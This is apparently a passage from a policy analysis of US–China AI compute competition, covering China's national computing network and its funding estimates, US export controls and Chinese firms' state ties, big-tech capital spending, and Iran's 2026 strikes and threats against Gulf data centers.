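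That reading is still striking, because DeepMind was a British laboratory working on a board game and no American president had claimed credit for it. Stargate has an American setting, a national security rationale and Trump's personal endorsement. If military researchers connected AlphaGo with American power, the same connection would have been much easier to make with Stargate. This is an inference from one case, though, and Chinese analysts have since seen evidence against such a connection, such as Google's 2018 decision not to renew a Pentagon AI contract after its employees protested.

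### Did Beijing respond?

There is very little evidence of what China's leaders themselves believe. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, has studied the writings of PLA officers and defense industry engineers to supplement official statements, which critics can dismiss as empty talk. These writings reveal more about practical military thinking, but the officers and engineers don't set national policy, and some may exaggerate American abilities in order to win funding for their own projects.

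Xi Jinping's public remarks also do not show whether he thinks companies such as OpenAI act for Washington. In October 2018 he convened the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, for a study session on AI. China Brief (2025) describes this as one of the first times that China's top leaders explicitly treated AI as a strategic lever for national power. The session shows only that Xi thought AI mattered to states.

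It is also hard to show that any Chinese policy was a response to Stargate. The best candidate is the state-owned Bank of China's plan to provide at least 1 trillion yuan (about $137 billion) of support for the AI industry over five years. The bank announced the plan within days of the White House event, but is very unlikely to have drawn up a five-year program that quickly. The Chinese state had already set up a 60 billion yuan AI investment fund on January 17, before Trump took office.

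The PLA was discussing artificial general intelligence and warfare before Trump announced Stargate. *PLA Daily*, the armed forces' official newspaper, published *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* on January 21, 2025, the date of the announcement. Beijing is 13 hours ahead of Washington in winter, so the paper came out before Trump spoke, and the article could not have been a response to Stargate. Its translator notes that editors review the paper's contents for agreement with military and party positions.

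American export controls explain Chinese policy better than Stargate does. ChinaFile's *Is China About to Produce the Next ‘Sputnik Moment’?* includes the argument that the controls, beginning in Trump's first term, set off a "Sputnik decade" in China, although Beijing's interest in technological self-sufficiency goes back to the founding of the People's Republic. The controls were clearly acts of the American government, and they cut Chinese companies off from chips they wanted to buy. To show that Stargate had a separate effect, a historian would need a Chinese document that cited it as a reason for a decision, or a change of plan that neither the controls nor existing programs could explain. Even a sudden rise in Chinese spending after January 2025 would be ambiguous, because China's DeepSeek had released its R1 model the day before Trump's announcement, giving Beijing a success to build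 on.

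## China's national computing network and how it was read in the United States

Chinese analysts of Stargate had to judge how far the American government was involved in a private project. American analysts of China's build-out already know that the government is involved, because it openly plans part of the construction. China's national computing network is a program to link public and private data centers so that computing work can go wherever capacity is available. Americans disagree about what Beijing wants the network for, and the published figures do not make clear how much public money is in it.

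### Eight hubs and ten clusters

Most of China's demand for computing comes from its eastern cities, where data centers are expensive to build. The west has land, wind and sunshine but fewer customers. In 2022 the government launched "East Data, West Computing" to pair western electricity with eastern demand. But according to Science and Technology Daily's *Progress in Integrated Computing Network Construction* (2026), most facilities have been built region by region, which has produced scattered "computing silos" with different technical standards. The national network is meant to connect them.

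Strider and SCSP's *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025) lists the eight regional hubs that planners designated. Four cover the main centers of demand: Beijing and its surroundings, the Yangtze River Delta around Shanghai, the Greater Bay Area around Hong Kong and Guangzhou, and Chengdu-Chongqing. The other four are Guizhou, Inner Mongolia, Gansu and Ningxia, where planners wanted the largest data centers and the computing work that can tolerate some delay. Planners also marked out ten clusters within the hubs for construction.

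Qingyang, a city in Gansu, had no large server halls when the government chose it in 2021. By the end of 2025 it had more than 110 EFLOPS of computing capacity, according to People's Daily's *How is China Building a National Integrated Computing Power Network?* (2026), and 22 more buildings were planned for 2026. One EFLOPS is a quintillion calculations a second, which in theory takes about a thousand H100 chips at the precision usual for AI. So many companies probably would not have picked Qingyang without the government's encouragement.

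Companies did not always build where Beijing wanted. In 2023 the government demanded that the hubs take 60% of all new capacity and ordered "rigid implementation". Strider and SCSP suspect from the stronger tone that earlier construction had not followed the plan. By March 2026 the hubs held over 80% of the country's AI capacity. That share overstates the plan's effect, because the hubs include the regions around Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen, where companies would have built anyway.

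The network became more politically important in 2026. The 15th Five-Year Plan (2026–2030) includes computing power in its part on "Digital China", according to the contents page of the plan's outline. In April the leadership made computing one of six national infrastructure networks, alongside water, power grids, telecommunications, underground pipes and logistics. Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026) put the country's AI capacity at 2,185 EFLOPS in June, up 177% in a year. The industry ministry wants 9,800 EFLOPS by 2030, according to the Hangzhou government's *China to invest 3.8 trillion yuan in information infrastructure by 2030* (2026). Meeting that target would take growth of roughly 40% a year, far slower than the recent pace, though the ministry may have chosen a target it is sure to beat.

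### Moving the work between regions

The network sends computing jobs to data centers with spare capacity, because computing power can't be transmitted the way electricity can. A user submits a job with its data and specifies the deadline, the budget and the type of chip. A scheduling platform compares the request with its record of free capacity, chooses a site and sends the data there. The site runs the job and returns the result.

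Distance limits which data centers a job can use. In Hubei province, a system belonging to China Mobile, a state-owned telecom carrier, takes 1 millisecond to reach a data center in the same city and 10 milliseconds to reach the national hubs from Wuhan. Remote surgery needs the shortest delay available, but someone training a large model or rendering a film can wait in a queue for a distant site.

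The network, which pools many half-empty data centers, is better suited to filling idle chips with ordinary jobs than to assembling the computing power for a record-breaking model. Chips in a large training run constantly exchange updates, which is much easier inside one site than between provinces. The Five-Year Plan separately proposes exploring "ultra-large" clusters for training such models.

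A scheduler has to know which chips are free before it can assign work to them. Pengcheng Laboratory, a research institute in Shenzhen, runs a test platform that in June covered about 72% of China's AI computing capacity. By September the industry ministry was claiming that monitoring was coordinated nationwide, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026).

As of mid-2026, Beijing could monitor most of the country's AI chips but had no settled system for assigning work to them. Zhang Huawei, who manages China Mobile's scheduling product, told People's Daily that it was still an open question whether the network needed a single scheduling authority and how its members would share the benefits. A foreign analyst might still worry about the monitoring, because a government that knows where the idle chips are could commandeer them more quickly.

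### Owners, operators and users

Strider and SCSP identified 207 Chinese AI data centers announced before March 2025, about half of them already running. They counted 318 organizations as owners, operators or technology suppliers: 228 companies, 77 government bodies and 13 universities or research institutes. Most of the government bodies were local authorities or agencies that run high-tech zones.

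A Chinese company may belong to the state. Two state-owned companies and Huawei, the telecom and chip maker, set up the Chengdu Intelligent Computing Center for about $1.5 billion. China Mobile, which is building gigawatt-scale AI campuses, is publicly traded but mainly state-owned. Alibaba, Tencent and other private companies also own large data centers.

The known customers are mostly civilian. A hospital in Hubei uses the network to analyze CT scans, and start-ups rent computing power they could not afford to build. The national platform's marketplace has more than 10,000 business users and over 200 providers. Local governments give some customers vouchers toward the bill. 廉 (2026) reports that Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, sets aside 128 million yuan a year (about $19 million) for its computing and AI industry, including 50 million yuan of computing vouchers. The city also has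 a 3 billion yuan investment fund for the wider technology sector. These sums are small compared with investment in the industry, which runs to trillions of yuan.

### The $295 billion report

On June 9, 2026, Bloomberg's *China preps $295 billion plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* reported a much larger plan, citing people familiar with the matter. It said China's top economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), was working with other agencies on a draft plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years on linked data centers. China Mobile, China Telecom and other state firms would operate most of them. Chinese suppliers would provide at least 80% of the technology, including the AI chips, which would squeeze out Nvidia. Most of the money would come from government bonds and state investment funds, and the rest from bank loans and private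 capital. The discussions were at an early stage, and the sources warned that details could change.

Trivium China, a consultancy that follows Chinese policy, replied the next day in *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026). It pointed out that officials had given the 2 trillion yuan figure in January 2025, when three agencies published guidelines on national data infrastructure.

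Trivium was right about the number, but officials had applied it to something broader. *National data infra design underway* (Fan, 2025) reports their forecast of 400 billion yuan a year of direct investment in "data infrastructure", which covers networks and data security as well as computing power. Xinhua reported at the time that the forecast was a preliminary industry estimate. It included spending by investors of all kinds, whereas Bloomberg's sources described a narrower program that would be funded mostly with public money. The two could be the same plan at different stages, or the matching figures could be a coincidence. Trivium's reply did not address the more interesting parts of Bloomberg's report, which were the carriers' role, the quota for Chinese technology and the government bonds.

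The official figure doubled on July 31, when NDRC spokesman Jiang Yi said that computing networks would attract 4 trillion yuan of new direct investment between 2026 and 2030, according to Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026). Like the earlier figure, this is not a budget. 每日经济新闻's *国家发改委：机构测算“十五五”时期算力网建设将新增直接投资4万亿元* (2026) reports the Chinese wording, in which Jiang attributed the estimate to "relevant institutions" that he did not name.

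| Date | Who gave the figure | Five-year total | What it covers | Where the money comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | National Data Administration | 2 trillion yuan | Data infrastructure, including networks and security | Direct investment of all kinds |
| June 2026 | People familiar with a draft plan | 2 trillion yuan | Linked data centers, without Alibaba or Tencent | Mainly government bonds and state funds |
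| July 2026 | NDRC spokesman | 4 trillion yuan | Computing networks | Mainly enterprises |

Jiang did not say what share of the 4 trillion yuan would be public money. He said only that building computing capacity relies mainly on enterprise investment and would therefore leave enormous room for private investors. But in China, "enterprise" covers state-owned companies such as China Mobile as well as private ones such as Alibaba. If the government sold bonds and invested the proceeds in a carrier, the carrier's new data center could still count as enterprise investment.

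A rough estimate has to assume that Jiang's 4 trillion yuan includes all of Bloomberg's 2 trillion, which nobody has confirmed. Bonds and state funds would pay for more than half of Bloomberg's sum, and so for more than a quarter of Jiang's. If they paid for all of Bloomberg's sum and none of the rest, they would cover half of Jiang's. This leaves out whatever the carriers invest from their own profits, which a foreign government might reasonably count as state money too.

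Other Chinese totals overlap with these, so adding them would count some spending twice. The industry ministry's plan includes 3.8 trillion yuan for all information infrastructure. Bloomberg's sources also said including the power grid could bring their total to at least $735 billion (about 5 trillion yuan). But Xu (2026), in *NDRC*, reports that in May the planners had already given a figure of over 5 trillion yuan for the power grid alone.

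### How it compares with American spending

Spread evenly over five years, $295 billion is $59 billion a year, about 8% of the $725 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend in 2026. Trivium made a similar comparison and called the Chinese figure "peanuts". Jiang's figure of 4 trillion yuan ($589 billion) comes to $118 billion a year over the same period, or 16% of the four companies' planned spending.

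These percentages compare different things. Bloomberg's sum leaves out Alibaba, Tencent and other private companies, which are the closest Chinese equivalents of the four American companies. The American sum includes all capital spending by those four companies worldwide, even on Amazon's warehouses. It also covers a single year of very fast growth, while the Chinese figure is an average over a period in which spending could rise steeply toward the end.

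Labor, components and construction also cost less in China, and local governments offer incentives. But buildings account for less of the spending than equipment does. At Alphabet, servers and networking equipment recently took 65% of spending on technical infrastructure, and Chinese AI chips perform worse than Nvidia's best. The same money probably buys more building in China than in Texas, but perhaps less computing. Even if 4 trillion yuan bought twice as much in China as it would in America, it would match only about a third of the American figure.

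The comparison is evidence against reading the state plan, on its own, as an attempt to outspend the United States. It is less informative about military danger, because an army could do a great deal with a small part of either sum.

### A campaign with the military at its center?

The most alarming of the American readings came in June 2025 from Strider, which sells intelligence to businesses and governments, and the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a nonprofit that promotes American technological competitiveness. They called the construction a "state-driven, globally networked campaign to gain enduring asymmetric advantage" and said the PLA was a central beneficiary.

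The planning documents support the first half of this fairly well. The central government chose the hubs, set a national target of 300 EFLOPS for 2025 and told builders how much of it should serve AI. It has had less success getting local governments to follow its plans, and it now wants to stop them wasting money on data centers nobody needs.

The evidence for the military half of the claim is weaker. China's 2017 national AI plan calls for civilian and military users to share innovation resources, which is a good reason to expect the PLA to take an interest. The later documents on computing, as Strider and SCSP summarize them, are mostly about network delay, clean electricity, prices and regional balance. A 2023 document encourages Chinese companies to build computing facilities abroad. Strider and SCSP suggest that PLA forces overseas could use these facilities, but the document does not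 propose this. The lack of military language is only weak evidence of peaceful intent, because a government would be unlikely to publish plans for secret military computing.

Strider and SCSP also searched the records of the 318 organizations and their parent companies, 856 in all. They found that 88, or about 10%, had ties to the PLA, the defense industry or organizations under American restrictions. The definition is broad enough to include any registered PLA supplier and any customer of a restricted company. Under an equivalent American definition, all four companies that share the Pentagon's cloud contract would count as having military ties.

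A count of organizations can also understate the connection, because a few of them may run a large share of the data centers. China Telecom, one of the carriers in Bloomberg's report, published joint AI research with the PLA's National University of Defense Technology in 2025. The Chengdu center advertises "smart military" services, including developing drones and analyzing combat data. These examples show that parts of the Chinese military can get access to the data centers and that some operators want its business. They don't show how much computing the PLA buys, which one would need to know before calling it a central beneficiary.

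The planners give a more mundane motive. Li Chao, an NDRC spokeswoman, said in May that the six networks were a powerful way to raise domestic demand, which has been weak since China's property bust. Over the same five years, the commission expects more investment in gas, water and heating pipes (about 5 trillion yuan) than in computing, and the pipes are hard to see as a bid for dominance. An army could still find the data centers useful, but raising demand is a reason to build them that has nothing to do with the United States.

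### Making scarce chips go further

Kendra Schaefer, a partner at Trivium China, reads the network mainly as a response to American export controls. In DigiChina's *Technology in China’s 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a collection of expert comments, she argues that China cannot do much more to speed up its chip engineers but can waste fewer of the chips it has. The national network would send work to underused data centers. Central planners would stop local officials from building in the wrong places, and businesses would move from their own server rooms to shared clouds such as Alibaba's and Huawei's. She cites an estimate that about 28% of Chinese computing has moved to the cloud, compared with roughly 60% in the United States.

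The plan's text fits the view that the network is meant to use computing resources more efficiently. It calls for the "orderly construction" of computing infrastructure and for more public cloud services. There was also plenty of waste to remove. A vice president of the server maker Sugon's Henan company, quoted in a Guiyang newspaper in July, said that shared scheduling had raised the use of computing resources on its network from under 50% to full load. Sugon sells such systems, so the claim of full load is partly advertising, but the earlier figure is believable. Kong and Li (2026), writing from Singapore in *From "Digital Foundations" to "AI Everywhere"*, also describe the network as part of an "efficiency-first" approach, and they warn that China may be building too much capacity.

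Schaefer's reading explains the scheduling better than it explains the 80% quota Bloomberg reported. A buyer who cared only about efficiency would take the best chips available, and by June Washington had agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a chip one generation behind its best. Beijing seems willing to give up some performance now so that the United States can't cut off its supply later. This is a defensive security motive, but a rival can easily mistake it for preparation to attack.

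The plan also contains language that a worried American could quote. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, another contributor to the DigiChina collection, notes its talk of winning "the strategic initiative" in fierce international competition and finds the resemblance to the American action plan striking. An American analyst who dismisses Washington's talk of dominance as salesmanship would have to be similarly skeptical of Beijing's slogans, or explain why they deserve to be taken more seriously.

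### How much credit private companies deserve

*Full Stack* (2025), by the American research organization RAND, attributes most of the growth in China's AI industry to innovation at private technology companies. It says the state helps by providing research money, talent and cheaper computing, but sometimes wastes resources by giving AI chips to the wrong companies. The Five-Year Plan partly supports this view. Ben Murphy, who manages translations at CSET, notes that the plan devotes a whole chapter to making companies the mainstay of innovation, and he reads this as an admission that state laboratories have struggled to turn discoveries into products.

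RAND's claim and Strider and SCSP's conflict less than they seem to, because RAND mostly describes who makes better models and gets people to use them, while Strider and SCSP describe who builds data centers and who might use them. A private company could develop the best model in China and run it in a state carrier's data center. RAND also says that Chinese leaders want AI to improve the country's military capabilities, so it does not regard private success as proof of peaceful intent.

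RAND wrote a year before Bloomberg reported on the draft plan, which broadly aims to connect the country's scattered facilities by 2028. If the plan goes ahead as Bloomberg's sources described, state carriers will run a larger share of the data centers and private developers may depend on them more. Bloomberg could not establish how the state network would work alongside the data centers that Alibaba, Tencent and others have built for themselves, and much will depend on that arrangement.

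## How Washington came to treat private Chinese technology companies as arms of the state

State carriers may end up running much of China's national computing network, but Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are private companies with their own large data centers. Many American officials no longer think the difference matters much. Kot quotes Antony Blinken, secretary of state under President Biden, as saying that in China "there's really no distinction between private companies and the state". In the 1990s, American policy was based on the assumption that an exporter could sell a powerful computer to a Chinese business without helping the PLA.

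### From individual buyers to a whole country

Kot examines whether Washington tightened its export controls as Chinese companies became harder to tell apart from the state and the military. He uses process tracing, which means following a sequence of events to see whether the supposed cause came first and whether it plausibly led to the result. He proposes that a fall in China's country-level distinguishability increased the American sense of threat, which he measures by the strictness of the controls.

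No accepted scale exists for the cause, so Kot put together his own indicators. He looks at the state's role in financing and running companies, the military's purchases of commercial technology, companies' legal obligations, and former defense factories that now sell to civilians. He relies mainly on English-language sources because he wants to know what Americans believed about China, which was not always accurate.

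The United States banned arms sales to China after the Tiananmen crackdown of 1989, but its companies still wanted to sell commercial electronics there. Washington responded by judging each buyer. Under a 1996 rule, a civilian buyer in China could import a computer capable of up to 7 billion theoretical operations a second without a license, while the limit for a military buyer was 2 billion. A 2007 rule confirmed that the general policy was to approve exports for civilian use.

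This seemed workable because Beijing was selling off small state firms and had begun admitting entrepreneurs to the Communist Party. Some of the confidence was wishful. In 1998 Premier Zhu Rongji tried to explain to former President George H. W. Bush that China was turning state firms into corporations, not privatizing them. Bush reportedly replied, "We know what's going on."

Xi Jinping, who became party leader in 2012, pulled companies closer to the state. He made military-civil fusion, the policy of joining civilian and defense industry, a national strategy in 2016. A 2017 law requires every organization to assist national intelligence work. State bodies also bought golden shares, typically 1% stakes, in subsidiaries of Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. The share in ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary let the internet regulator name a board member. The state also often invests early in younger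 companies. Of the Chinese AI companies with both government and private venture capital, 71% got the government's money first.

Washington first responded by adding more individual buyers to the Commerce Department's Entity List, which identifies foreign organizations that need a license to receive certain American goods. Kot collected the official reason for each listing and used a language model to sort the reasons into categories. He ran the model twice with different instructions and checked doubtful cases by hand.

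| Main reason for listing a Chinese entity | May 2019 | March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Military use in China | 132 | 712 |
| Diversion of goods to Russia | 2 | 132 |
| Other diversion | 48 | 139 |
| Human rights | 0 | 76 |

Military use accounts for 66% of the increase. By April 2025 China had 1,065 entries, almost as many as Russia, which was fighting a war in Ukraine. The list counts affiliates separately, though, so these figures overstate the number of independent companies. The best-known listing, that of the telecom company Huawei in May 2019, also added 68 affiliates. Washington said at the time that it was listing Huawei mainly for violating sanctions on Iran, not because of a finding about the PLA.

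On October 7, 2022, Washington largely stopped distinguishing between Chinese buyers in its controls on advanced AI chips. New rules required a license to send these chips, and the equipment for making them, to anyone in China, whether a hospital or a missile designer. Kot quotes two export control experts, Martijn Rasser and Kevin Wolf, who said officials now considered China's ability to make such chips a danger "regardless of any particular application, end user, or end use".

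### Could general rivalry explain the same change?

Kot studied a single case, and he recognizes that a simpler explanation might fit it. A government that already fears China may restrict trade and, for the same reason, decide that all Chinese companies are alike. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need to compare two periods when hostility was equal but Chinese companies were easier to tell apart from the state in one of them. Kot doubts that two such periods exist. He also treats the distinction between companies and the state as a matter of interpretation, not objective fact, and concludes that this interpretation and the sense of threat shape each other. That may well be true, but it makes his theory hard to refute.

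General rivalry better explains the largest policy swings in his history. President Nixon lifted the embargo on non-strategic goods in 1971, when Mao's China had virtually no private companies to distinguish from the state. In the 1980s the United States sold China torpedoes, artillery-locating radar and equipment for making artillery shells, because both countries feared the Soviet Union.

The 1990s fit Kot's theory better. Relations worsened after Tiananmen and again during the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96, yet civilian sales became easier. But commercial pressure could also explain the easier sales, because the Western body that coordinated export controls had dissolved in 1994 and European companies were ready to take any business that Americans turned away.

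Recent reversals in Washington's policy also count against a strong version of the theory, because the structure of China's economy changes too slowly to explain them. By June 2026 Washington had agreed to let Nvidia sell China its H200 chip, although Beijing had not repealed the intelligence law or given up its golden shares. But in November Washington tightened the rules on Chinese companies' remote use of advanced American chips in overseas data centers, according to The Business Times' *Tencent Q3 revenue growth slows, cloud unit benefits from AI demand*.

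Rivalry, lobbying and trade bargaining probably explain most of how strict the controls are. Kot's concept is more useful for explaining their form, because a list of forbidden buyers is of little use once officials doubt they can tell those buyers from others.

### What the Chinese military buys from private companies

Procurement records show that many private Chinese companies already sell to the PLA willingly. The American case for treating them as arms of the state would be weak if it relied only on laws that might make them help the PLA.

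*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a CSET study by McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), draws on 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The researchers used language models to find the notices and extract the details, and checked a sample by hand. They found that 1,560 organizations had won at least one contract, and looked more closely at the 338 that had won two or more, crediting subsidiaries' contracts to their parent organizations.

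Of those 338 organizations, 243 were companies that reported no state ownership. They won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned companies or research institutions. But state-owned companies won more money, $242.9 million compared with $100.8 million, and their average contract was over four times as large. The top state-owned supplier, the defense electronics group CETC, won 90 contracts, while the top supplier in the private category, the speech software company iFlytek Digital, won 20.

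McFaul and colleagues labelled companies private based on what the companies said about themselves, and they expect many to have indirect or hidden ties to the state. Even so, the finding agrees with an earlier CSET study, which Kot cites, in which private companies made up 61% of the known suppliers in the PLA's published AI contracts for 2020. Fewer than 3.5% of the relevant civilian companies took part in military development and production in 2016, according to official sources that Kot also cites. So private companies can be common among the PLA's suppliers even if most private companies sell it nothing.

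Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found dozens of requests on a PLA procurement site over six months in 2025 for tools built on models from DeepSeek, a private AI company. That is a small number for a site that posts about 25,000 notices a day. Private companies won most of the contracts, though the study gives no exact count. One of the largest went to Shanxi 100 Trust, a private hardware company that uses Huawei's chips and is cleared for classified work.

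A contract for a DeepSeek tool does not necessarily involve DeepSeek, because anyone can download its main models. In 2024 Reuters reported that PLA-linked researchers had built a military tool on Meta's downloadable Llama model, but this was not generally seen as a sign that Meta worked for Beijing. A Chinese state fund's investment in DeepSeek makes the company's independence more doubtful, but the procurement documents alone don't establish whether it is independent.

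These purchases are good evidence that the PLA can buy AI from private companies and that plenty of them want its business. American officials can reasonably assume that it could also rent these companies' computing power.

Military contracts are poor evidence of why anyone built the data centers. The contracts in the CSET study that included a price came to $535.5 million over two years, and Alibaba alone spent about 14 times as much on capital projects in one quarter of 2026. Secret contracts would raise the military total, perhaps by a lot. But the published ones that McFaul and colleagues describe are for things like drones, flight simulators and translation software, rather than space in a large data center. Most of the private sellers are also small, while some of China's largest companies are building the data centers.

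### What the largest companies spend

Alibaba's capital spending was 50.5 billion yuan ($7.5 billion) in the third quarter of 2026, up 60% from a year earlier. The company attributed the increase to strong customer demand, more expensive components, the extra computing that AI agents need, and uneven timing of purchases, according to Eastmoney's *阿里巴巴：截至2026年9月30日止季度 资本支出504.77亿元* (2026). Tencent spent 81.4 billion yuan (about $12 billion) in the same quarter, up 527% and more than it spent in all of 2025, according to Eastmoney's *资本开支814亿、同比增527%* (2026). ByteDance, which owns TikTok, is not publicly listed, so outsiders depend on press reports. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that ByteDance planned to spend about 160 billion yuan in 2026.

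Even after these increases, Alibaba and Tencent together spent just under 10% as much in the quarter as Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, up from about 5% or 6% a year earlier.

The low spending may partly reflect trouble buying chips, so it is weak evidence that these companies weren't part of a national drive. In late 2025 Tencent said a shortage was holding back its cloud business because it was keeping AI chips for its own use instead of renting them to customers. Chinese companies have also rented computing power abroad, and rent does not always count as capital spending.

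A company's capital spending can leave out much of what it pays for computing power, as Tencent's latest accounts show. The Standard's *Tencent Q3 adjusted profit down 5.7pc* (2026) reports that Tencent's free cash flow for the quarter was minus 69.1 billion yuan, but would have been plus 16.9 billion without advance payments for computing power. Those payments came to 86 billion yuan, more than the company's capital spending. They may cover several future quarters, so they shouldn't all be counted as spending for this one, but a foreign analyst who looked only at capital spending would miss them.

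The spending is hurting profits, as it is in the United States. TechNode's *Alibaba’s AI spending lifts capex 75% as quarterly profit falls 76%* (2026) covers the June quarter. The Straits Times' *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth* reports that revenue from AI cloud and computing services rose 53% in the September quarter, but free cash flow was minus 34.5 billion yuan. Alibaba's shares had fallen about 40% since the start of the year, partly because of the AI spending and partly because Chinese consumers were buying less.

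Alibaba's managers have tried to reassure shareholders without cutting back. The finance chief promised "disciplined investments" and a return to positive free cash flow, according to Asianet Newsable's *BABA Stock Edges Lower Premarket After Q2 Earnings*. In August the company launched a $10 billion share sale to pay for data centers and other computing infrastructure. Alibaba is behaving much as Alphabet does. Both companies have customers who are paying for more computing and shareholders who worry about the cost, so an analyst who takes Alphabet's accounts as evidence of a commercial motive should give Alibaba's similar weight.

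### Companies that bargain with the state

Scholars of Chinese business often describe private companies as bargaining with the state more than taking orders from it. According to research Kot cites, many entrepreneurs joined the Communist Party or sought seats in its advisory bodies to advance their own interests, much as American companies lobby. Others cultivated officials because they could not count on the courts to protect their property. Some scholars find that the party's growing presence inside private companies has changed what the companies say more than what they do. Kot replies that the appearance of influence is enough to make foreign governments suspicious.

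The state usually has more leverage in this bargaining. In November 2020 regulators stopped the share sale of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, shortly after its founder Jack Ma criticized them in public. Ma then largely disappeared from view and did not resurface at a high-profile event with Xi until 2025. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that the internet regulator had told companies including Alibaba and ByteDance to stop buying one of Nvidia's chips. Both episodes show that the state can overrule private companies. They also show that the companies had plans of their own, since regulators would not have needed to intervene if Ma and the chip buyers had already been doing what Beijing wanted.

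A foreign government can accept all this and still worry, because a Chinese company that bargains with the state in peacetime may have to obey it in a war. China's 2017 National Intelligence Law gives the company little legal ground to refuse.

### The Galaxy campus

Envision, a private Chinese company best known for wind turbines, is building a data center campus called Galaxy in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia. Tom's Hardware covered the project under the headline *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus to rival US Stargate*, which names China as the builder, although the article is about Envision. The article draws on a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis, whose staff visited the site in September.

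Envision finished the first 120 megawatts in under a year, and SemiAnalysis estimates that it did so at a fifth of the cost of comparable American projects. The full campus should have up to 800 megawatts for computing equipment by the end of 2027. That is close to the roughly 820 megawatts at Stargate's campus in Abilene, Texas, but about 8% of the 10 gigawatts that Stargate's partners promised in total. Computing power also depends on chips, and Chinese companies still have trouble getting the best ones.

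The decision to build looks commercial. Envision is developing the campus for two internet companies, which Tom's Hardware does not name, and can sell electricity as well as floor space. Its nearby wind farms have a capacity of 420 megawatts. If they run at 35% to 40% of capacity, which is typical there, they would supply 60% to 70% of the electricity the first two phases need. Government planners had some influence on the location, since they made Inner Mongolia one of the national network's hubs, but cheap land and strong wind would attract a data center developer anyway.

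It is less clear who is paying. Envision presumably pays for the buildings and power equipment and recovers the cost from its tenants, who may buy their own servers. Nobody has published the contracts, so outsiders can't tell whether state banks lent the money or the local government provided cheap land.

There is no public evidence that the state or the PLA uses Galaxy. They might use it through the tenants, so the tenants' identities matter more than Envision's. If a tenant rents out computing power, a military laboratory could become its customer without Envision knowing. The intelligence law would also apply to all three companies.

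The state could almost certainly stop the project, because it controls the land, the permits and the grid, but local officials have little reason to do so. The surrounding industrial zone has 22 data center projects under way and nearly 30,000 construction workers, according to a local report that SemiAnalysis cites.

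## Iran's attacks and threats against American data centers in the Gulf

Official statements, military journals and export rules are indirect evidence of how a government sees a rival's data centers. Iran provided more direct evidence in March 2026, when it attacked some American data centers in the Gulf with drones. But Iran was at war at the time, so the attacks are an uncertain guide to how a rival would see the same buildings in peacetime.

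The war began on February 28, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran responded with missiles and drones against Israel and the Gulf states that host American forces. On March 1, drones hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division. AWS at first said only that "objects" had struck a site and started a fire. According to 404 Media, AWS put the time at about 4:30 a.m. Pacific, late afternoon in the Gulf. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reports that AWS confirmed a day later that drones had "directly struck" both sites and that a nearby strike had damaged a third, in Bahrain. The Stack cites AWS as saying the Bahrain facilities went offline on March 2, though many accounts date all the damage to March 1.

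AWS groups its data centers into "availability zones" so that one can take over when another fails. The strikes badly damaged two of the three UAE zones at once, according to Abuwasel (2026), in *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes*. Banking, payment and delivery apps stopped working for many people. Moffet and Travers (2026), in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, describe the attack as probably the first direct military strike on an American hyperscaler. American and Israeli forces also reportedly bombed at least two data centers in Tehran on March 5, according to Lawfare.

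### Two warnings and a video

About ten days after the strikes, the Iranian news agency Tasnim warned that American companies that had supplied technology to Israel's military were legitimate targets. On March 31 the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the branch of Iran's armed forces that had claimed the AWS attacks, named 18 companies. G42 is Emirati and Spire Solutions is a cybersecurity distributor based in Dubai, although reports usually call all 18 companies American. The list included JPMorgan, Tesla and Boeing but not Amazon, whose data centers Iran had already hit.

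The IRGC called American technology and AI companies "the primary element in designing and tracking assassination targets", according to IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations*. The IRGC threatened to destroy a company's facility for every further assassination in Iran, starting at 8 p.m. Tehran time on April 1.

The next threat was a video about Stargate UAE, a data center campus under construction in Abu Dhabi. In it, Brigadier General Ebrahim Zolfaghari said Iran would retaliate if the United States carried out its threats against Iran's power plants. Zolfaghari is the spokesman for Khatam al-Anbiya, the headquarters that coordinates Iran's armed forces. Tom's Hardware's *Iran threatens ‘complete and utter annihilation’ of OpenAI's $30B Stargate* (2026) quotes him listing the targets as Israel's power plants, energy infrastructure and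 information technology, along with similar companies in the region that had American shareholders. The video then zoomed in on the Stargate site, which it claimed Google had hidden on its maps.

Reports differ on when the video came out. Another Day in the Empire's *Iran Threatens Retaliatory Strike on Stargate AI Project in UAE* gives April 5, and other outlets covered it only on April 6. But the Tom's Hardware article reproduces April 3 social media posts about the video, so the later dates probably reflect reposts and slow coverage.

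### What happened afterward

Small Wars Journal's *Iran’s Stargate Threat* (2026) reports that a ceasefire was in place by April 9. Iran is not known to have hit Stargate UAE. Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026) reports that in August an executive at Khazna, the Emirati company building the data centers, said work had continued without delays. Khazna had a motive to reassure its customers, but Tehran Times' *Iranian strikes force UAE to dismantle plans for its AI mega-campus* (2026) does not claim a hit either, though an Iranian newspaper would have had good reason to publicize one.

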